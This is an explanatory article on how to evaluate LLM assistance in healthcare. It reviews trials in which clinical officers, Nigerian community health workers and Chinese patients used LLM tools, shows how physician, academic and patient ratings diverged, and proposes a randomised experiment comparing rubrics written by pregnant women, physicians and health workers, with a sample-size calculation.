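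Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is therefore compatible with either a moderate benefit or no benefit. In absolute terms, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (range 13 fewer to one more).

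The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high for notes written with the tool. Patients were equally satisfied with both groups of officers (median score 4 out of 5), although they never saw the tool. A developer who had only the physicians' ratings would have been confident that the tool helped. It may have, but any effect on patients was too small for a trial of this size to detect.

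### The same patients, seen twice in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of raters more directly. In the study, 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, each saw a community health worker and then a physician. The health worker wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from an LLM. The physician examined the patient independently and gave the actual treatment, then rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

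The health workers said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an error in only 0.5%. Yet when they left the study, 56% agreed that the LLM sometimes made errors. One likely reason for the gap is that they had to write an explanation for every error they reported. Developers who want health workers to report mistakes should make reporting a mistake as easy as approving an answer.

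The physicians who had examined the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and with only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

Academic physicians who only read the notes were much more positive. They reviewed 59 cases, chosen because the treating physicians had judged the original plan very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. According to the academics, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The treating physicians' ratings of the same cases showed a reduction of only four points, which wasn't statistically significant.

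The difference seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose revised plans included more treatment. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term danger better, while the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted they would keep taking the medicine. If so, someone who had visited these patients at home could have told the researchers which group was right.

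Laboratory tests provided a check on the health workers, the physicians and the feedback. The feedback led health workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, but only one test of each kind was positive. It didn't significantly reduce the number of cases they missed. The physicians also hadn't ordered tests for most of the patients with anaemia or a urinary infection, so even doctors who have examined a patient are an incomplete source of ground truth.

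Health workers also did little to filter the LLM's advice. About 53% of its recommendations would have brought a plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed. Abaluck and colleagues didn't ask patients to rate the plans, and they couldn't measure whether the feedback made patients healthier because the physicians treated everyone. A developer who collects ratings should record whether each rater met the patient or only read about them, since that may change the result.

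### Three rubrics for the same model

None of these studies tested whether users, experts or intermediaries write the best specification. The closest precedent is a Chinese chatbot that takes a patient's history before a hospital appointment. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in a trial with more than 2,000 patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Its designers had worked with patients, community health workers, nurses, doctors and administrators. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, explains that the trial compared the chatbot with usual care. Only a simulation with virtual patients compared it with a model trained on local medical conversations. In that simulation, the co-designed chatbot did better, while the other model reproduced the failings of local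 practice and offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases.

That comparison can't show which group's advice mattered, because all the groups worked on the same chatbot. The designers also used different methods for the two models, shaping one through its instructions and the other by further training. In a companion trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, residents and researchers acted out each other's points of view during the design, but the trial randomised people to e-learning and didn't test the design method.

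In a direct test, pregnant women, physicians and community health workers would get the same 200 questions about pregnancy. Each group would write a rubric with the same time, pay and help. A developer would then tune three copies of one model, one on each rubric, and keep everything else the same.

The developer would need several panels from each group, because one unusually thoughtful panel of health workers could make the whole profession look good. With five panels per group, the developer would have 15 rubrics and 15 tuned models, and could check whether the groups differed more from each other than panels within the same group did.

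New users would have to judge the answers, because the women who wrote a rubric might favour answers that follow it, and simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people who used an LLM identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. Neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients had predicted this failure.

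The researchers would randomly assign pregnant women to the models and measure which answers the women prefer when they first hear them, whether they still endorse the advice a few months later, and what happens to their health. The women's own rubrics could do better on the first measure and the health workers' on the second. Physicians would have to screen every model for dangerous advice before the trial, which would put some expert knowledge into all of them and make the groups harder to tell apart.

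The health outcome must be common enough to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p and q, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

women. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% would take almost 10,800 women per group. If the outcome were whether a woman is still taking her iron after a month, and the rates were 50% and 60%, it would take only about 384. Both numbers would have to be larger to allow for the variation between panels and for comparing three groups instead of two.

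The researchers could add a fourth group of models, tuned on rubrics that combine all three sources and keep their disagreements. If these models did no better than those tuned on the best single source, a developer could skip most of the procedure and consult only that source.
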